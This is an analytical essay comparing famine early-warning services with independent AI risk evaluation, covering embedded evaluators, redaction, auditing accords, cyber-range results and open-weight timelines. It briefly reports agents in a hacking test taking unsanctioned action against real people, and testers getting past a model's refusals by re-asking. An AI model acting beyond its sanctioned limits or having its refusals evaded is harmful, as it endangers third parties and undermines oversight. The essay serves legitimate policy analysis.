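The freeze on American foreign aid closed FEWS NET in January 2025, about a month after the Gaza dispute. *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* (Mersie, 2025) reports that the dismantling of USAID also crippled the IPC's ability to gather data. Aid agencies had used FEWS NET and the IPC as checks on each other, but both depended on American money.

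The famine researcher Daniel Maxwell warned that a lack of reliable data would make aid decisions more political. The Feinstein International Center's *What the FEWS NET closure means for famine prevention* quotes him as saying that "without the eyes and ears of the system" it was hard to say how anyone would now allocate emergency food.

The service returned after six months, but with gaps. NPR reports that the service has published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the autumn of 2025. In early August 2026, Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who runs the charity Refugees International, looked up Somalia while flying there and found only a grey outline on the map. A 14 August brief on the countries with the greatest food needs also left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen.

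The US government had cut aid to all three countries, and Konyndyk accused it of not wanting its own analysts to document the damage. The State Department cited access and cost as well as policy. There may be a less suspicious explanation, since a service built to direct American aid has less reason to study countries that receive little of it. But charities and other governments also use these reports to plan, and conditions in Somalia were getting worse at the time.

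The Rockefeller Foundation, other organisations and former USAID staff protested, and on 31 August the State Department promised to resume the reports. They could protest because anyone could see the gap on a public map. If FEWS NET had published a Somali forecast that was one phase too mild, outsiders would have found the error much harder to notice.

### Sudan's withdrawal from the IPC

In the same week as the Gaza dispute, Sudan's military-led government suspended its participation in the IPC, accusing the system of issuing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. A day later, the Famine Review Committee reported that five areas of Sudan were in famine and five more would probably follow by May. The government rejected the finding.

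The withdrawal didn't stop publication, because the committee doesn't need the working group's consent. But a government at war can still weaken a finding, because it issues visas and travel permits and controls some border crossings, so it can affect which districts surveyors and food aid trucks reach. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that the system loses credibility if governments can influence its results, "including where data is allowed to be collected".

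The US government was able to get a report withdrawn because it funded the work. Sudan's government couldn't stop the report, but it could make the next one harder to write. A secure warning service therefore needs funding that no single offended party can cut off, access to evidence, and the right to publish what it finds.

### One company with all three powers

An AI developer usually has all three of these powers over its own warnings, since it pays for the tests, owns the model and the records, and announces the result. In famine monitoring, the equivalent would be Sudan's army running the surveys and deciding whether to publish them.

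For several years, developers have let outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups used their own methods to look for deception and the ability to hack or plan laboratory work, among other things. This gives outsiders some say in which tests are run, but a group that receives only a model can't tell how the company trained it or what went wrong internally.

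Embedded evaluators are a newer arrangement, in which outsiders work within a company and see its internal records. Anthropic announced its first such agreement in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November.

### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

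Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets much of this standard. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because an evaluator needs a company's permission to assess it from the inside.

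Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and relies on authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ties would generally have to withdraw from an audit.

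Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the point about revocation still applies. The point about closeness is weaker than it looks, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November over the early warning threshold for automated research.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second METR report from the same day, shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

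The missing evidence bears on whether automation has doubled the pace of AI progress, which would meet Anthropic's research threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises what METR found in 11 weeks of work and about 15 interviews:

| METR's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-defined tasks, compared with before | About 2 times |
| Range, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
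| Pace when METR included other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI assistance | About 80% (tentative) |

If AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 2, it alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its original level. That is close enough to a doubling for the details to matter, and outsiders can't see many of them. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but other researchers could have debated them.

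Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate concern if faster AI research is itself the danger, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation. An outsider can't tell which motive is behind a particular deletion.

METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see that something was missing, as they could with the grey outline of Somalia.

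A risk assessment of AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. Early in 2026, METR assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

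### Four assessors at OpenAI

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says each group will work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

Four assessors are better than one. If they use different methods, one group may catch what another misses, and OpenAI would attract attention if it dropped a group that had just criticised it. But all four depend on OpenAI for access, much as FEWS NET and the IPC depended on USAID. An agreed scope can also leave out the most important subject, as when METR's investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach.

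A request for delay is weaker than a power to impose one, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse. Even a short delay can keep a warning from the public until after a release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. If an assessor had found a serious flaw on the day of that announcement and agreed to wait 30 days, the public would have read about it three days after the release.

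Some delays are justified. A report that explains how to get around a model's safeguards should wait until the developer has repaired them. A fair rule would let the assessor announce immediately that it had found a serious problem and publish the details later.

### The White House accord's auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They signed a White House accord in September that set no dates, then settled the deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes their commitment to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety".

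The companies will also announce a plan for technical safety controls by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By that date they "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

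The accord covers Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as well as the companies that already have embedded evaluators. But each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and none of the announced commitments requires the auditor to publish anything. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that reports privately to the company's managers.

An auditor also needs standards to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can check a company's books against accounting rules, so readers who know the rules can interpret a one-line opinion, but a one-line opinion from an AI auditor would tell them little. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public so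 that researchers can use it to develop standards.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a related problem in remarks that EconoTimes reports. When evaluators use inconsistent methods, as auditors working for different companies could, their results are hard to compare. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss what it can do with better software around it.

### What METR's arrangement still lacks

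METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to that of the Famine Review Committee. METR reaches its own conclusions, publishes them without a veto, and can say when something is missing. OpenAI's terms are similar but also allow for delay. The accord guarantees neither access nor publication.

| | Who can start a review | Access to evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine Review Committee | The country's working group, the IPC's central office or a global partner | Whatever others have been able to collect | The committee publishes its report |
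| METR at Anthropic | METR, while Anthropic allows it | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Within that scope | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Auditors under the accord | The company that hires them | Not specified | Not promised |

METR has better access than the committee does. Its staff can sit beside the engineers, whereas famine experts may have to judge a besieged camp from clinic records and interviews with people who escaped. But Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and no outside body can order a review instead. The committee still published after Sudan's government left the IPC. If METR lost its access, it could protest but would have little new to report.

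A law could fix this by letting a regulator require a review, as an IPC partner can request one. It could also have a neutral reviewer, rather than the company, settle disputes over redaction. The reviewer would see the confidential material and decide whether publishing a passage would help competitors or attackers.

Funding is harder to arrange. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Government money would make evaluators less dependent on developers, but FEWS NET was government-funded and still lost first a report and then six months of work. A government that wants its country's companies to beat China's might not welcome a warning about their best model.

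A safer design would combine fees from every large developer with contributions from several governments in a common fund. Suppose an evaluator needs $50 million a year and one government supplies $40 million. If that government withdraws, the evaluator can pay for only a fifth of its work. If ten contributors supply $5 million each, the evaluator can lose any one of them and still pay for nine-tenths of its work. Contributors should also commit the money for several years, so that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome report without risking next year's budget.

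## Where the comparison breaks down

An evaluator with secure funding and full access can still be wrong. Famine analysts usually discover their mistakes within months, when someone reassesses the district. AI evaluators have no past catastrophes to check their warnings against. AI abilities also grow faster than a drought develops. A developer can hold back a dangerous model, but nobody can recall it once the public has downloaded it.

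### How accurate famine forecasts are

Seyffer and colleagues compared projections for Somalia from 2017 to 2025 with the phase that the same service later gave each district:

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projected the right phase | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projected too severe a phase | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projected too mild a phase | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Share of errors that were off by only one phase | 93.3% | 96.9% |

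The IPC's slightly higher score doesn't show that its method is better, because FEWS NET was usually forecasting four to eight months ahead and the IPC two to five. Somalia is also hard to forecast. Earlier research found that FEWS NET's accuracy there was among the lowest for the countries it covers.

Both services were least accurate for Crisis and Emergency, where accuracy matters most because donors have to decide whether to act. They were right less than half the time for these phases. When they projected Emergency, conditions turned out milder more often than they matched the projection. The largest errors came near the end of major droughts or just after, when analysts expected hunger to last longer than it did. A donor who knows this can be more sceptical of a grim forecast once good rains have returned.

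AI evaluators can score forecasts of what models will be able to do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. Over a year, the first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth and the second 5.9-fold. AISI underestimated progress, the opposite of the famine services' errors, so planners who use such forecasts should expect dangerous abilities to arrive earlier than predicted.

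These forecasts cover ability only. Nobody can yet check how often a model with a given ability leads to a disaster.

### Substitutes for past disasters

Waiting for more data won't help much. Suppose experts disagree over whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent or 5 percent a year. A decade without one would happen about 90 percent of the time at the lower rate and 60 percent of the time at the higher, so it would only slightly favour the lower estimate.

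Near misses are more common than catastrophes. AISI had one when agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Suppose developers record 40 near misses a year, and one in 400 would have been catastrophic in slightly worse circumstances. That implies a catastrophe about every ten years. Developers can count the near misses, but the one-in-400 rate is a guess. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding which safeguards fail than for calculating the chance of a catastrophe.

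Expert forecasts can be scored if they are specific. In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. That fits the warning, but the warning gave no number or date, so we can't score it. We could have scored a forecast that gave a 70 percent chance of reported incidents doubling by June. Even then, someone who predicts ordinary attacks well may be poor at predicting an unprecedented one.

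Insurance offers another substitute. The US government requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise could produce useful estimates of an attack's cost, such as the losses from closing 50 hospitals for two weeks, but it would be much less informative about the attack's likelihood.

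AI evaluators have no past disasters to check their warnings against, but famine analysts have few. Less than 3 percent of the Somali projections of Emergency or worse were for famine, too few for Seyffer and colleagues to judge the accuracy of famine forecasts. Analysts build their track record on milder phases, which occur every year. AI evaluators could do the same by publishing dated probabilities for smaller harms, such as the number of hospitals that cyberattacks will shut down next year. A good record would be some reason to trust their warnings of larger harms, although a catastrophe might happen in a way that no small incident had revealed.

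### From no successes to no failures

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks by itself. In April 2026, according to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a much harder range with no planted way in.

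| Model | Release | Runs that broke into Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test conditions:

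- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.
- The network had automated defences, but no staff were watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. They were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.
- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

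The result therefore doesn't show that the models could get in from outside or avoid being caught by a security team. It also doesn't show the limit of their abilities, because they passed every time.

The jump from never to always also exaggerates how much the models improved. An attack on a range is a chain of steps, and one failed step can stop it. If an attack has 20 steps and a model gets through each one 80 percent of the time, it finishes about 1 percent of its runs. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 82 percent. Tests graded by difficulty show a smaller change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard tasks rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any task in the hardest group.

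Evaluators who want early warning should therefore report partial progress. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. Those averages would have shown that models were getting close to finishing even if none had finished.

Even with better indicators, there is little time to give warning. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out about two months apart, which is less than the time between most IPC updates. AISI published its findings almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, but the public got independent confirmation only after the models were in use.

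### Six months to prepare

Safeguards on these models protect people only until a similar model appears without them. That model is most likely to be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models overall.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it at six to seven months. A few months earlier, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

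OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if open models lag by six to seven months, one with similar hacking ability would appear in March or April 2027. This date is rough, and AISI cautions that we can't infer from past lags whether open models will match the latest jumps.

Still, open models lag behind closed ones, which restores some of the lead time that fast progress takes away. A dangerous result from a closed model is an early indicator of what open models may later do, and AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders. Because that time is so short, the Bangladesh flood plan is a better precedent for AI than drought relief.

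Attackers may already have followed this timetable once. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in AI models' hacking ability in April 2026. In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC later said that attacks began to rise that month. It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This is a single case, and the resellers may have been supplying closed models.

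In six months, a hospital can find forgotten servers, disconnect those that don't need the internet and practise restoring its records from backups. Replacing old scanners or passing a law probably takes longer, so that work has to start before any model crosses a threshold.

Hospitals also need to install updates faster. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

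A software fix protects a hospital only after someone there installs it, and small organisations have the fewest people to do so. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is fairly optimistic about the effort to fix software, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) he says the reported strain on security teams "seems like the system working". That is true of the people who find and fix flaws, but it leaves out the work of installing the fixes.

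### A hazard that somebody controls

Nobody can stop a drought, so a drought warning can only help people reduce the damage. An AI developer can delay a model, limit who may use it or strengthen its safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. An AI warning can be more useful than a drought warning because a few executives can act on it without moving grain or money across a continent.

An AI warning is also more likely to be disputed. A forecast of poor rain doesn't imply that anyone is at fault, but a company that would lose revenue by acting on a bad test result has a reason to challenge the test. If the company does delay the model and no attack follows, the warning can look like a false alarm. The same can happen with famine warnings, but anyone can at least confirm that the rains failed. The nearest equivalent for AI is to have outside testers confirm the dangerous ability while the company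 is still holding the model back.

A developer also controls only its own model. If a company delays a release by three months and a rival one month behind goes ahead, the delay keeps the ability off the market for only one month. A warning service should therefore track all the leading developers, and a rule that requires delay will achieve much more if it binds all of them.

Famines caused by war are a closer match to AI danger. An army that blocks food from a city causes the hunger and could end it by letting food in. Warnings about such famines are bitterly contested, as in Sudan and Gaza, so AI evaluators can learn more from these cases than from droughts.

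One lesson is to separate the finding from the blame. An IPC phase describes how hungry people are, not who is responsible, so experts can agree on the phase even if they disagree about the war. AI evaluators could similarly report what a model can do and leave a regulator to decide whether the company must wait. But a warning addressed to nobody is easy to ignore, so the regulator's decision should specify who has to act and by when.

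A besieging army may want the city to starve, but an AI developer gains nothing when criminals use its model to attack a hospital. Evaluators and developers mostly disagree about how large the danger is and who should pay to reduce it. Better evidence can help with the first disagreement.

### What nobody can take back

Late famine relief still saves lives. In Somalia in 2011, the main aid effort came too late for many people but reached others in time.

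A developer who publishes a model's weights has no such second chance because, as AISI explains, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people with the weights can often undo it easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights could also use it unmonitored and often undo its refusal training.

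Whether a model can be withdrawn after release affects when it makes sense to wait. Suppose releasing a model is worth $100 million if it is safe, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. Three more months of testing would show whether it is dangerous, but would reduce the value of a safe model to $95 million. A dangerous closed model would do $30 million of damage before its developer withdrew it, while an open one would do $300 million because nobody could withdraw it.

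| | Release now | Test for three months first |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = $87 million | 0.9 × 95 = $85.5 million |
| Open-weight model | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = $60 million | 0.9 × 95 = $85.5 million |

The model and the evidence are the same in both rows, but waiting is worthwhile only for the open release. Developers should therefore set a lower alert threshold for publishing weights than for selling access. They could also offer a model through their own service first and publish the weights after several months of monitored use. Holding back weights has a drawback, because open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and study how it works.

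The danger from an irreversible release can fade over time. Once a company has fixed a software flaw on all its machines, an old model can't use that flaw against them. An open model from 2026 may be nearly useless for attacking well-maintained systems in 2030, though still dangerous to a hospital running old software.

Biological weapons are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer than installing a software update. Removing dangerous material from the training data offers some protection. AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not last if someone trained the model further. The case for holding back weights is therefore stronger for models that could help make a biological weapon than for models that can hack.
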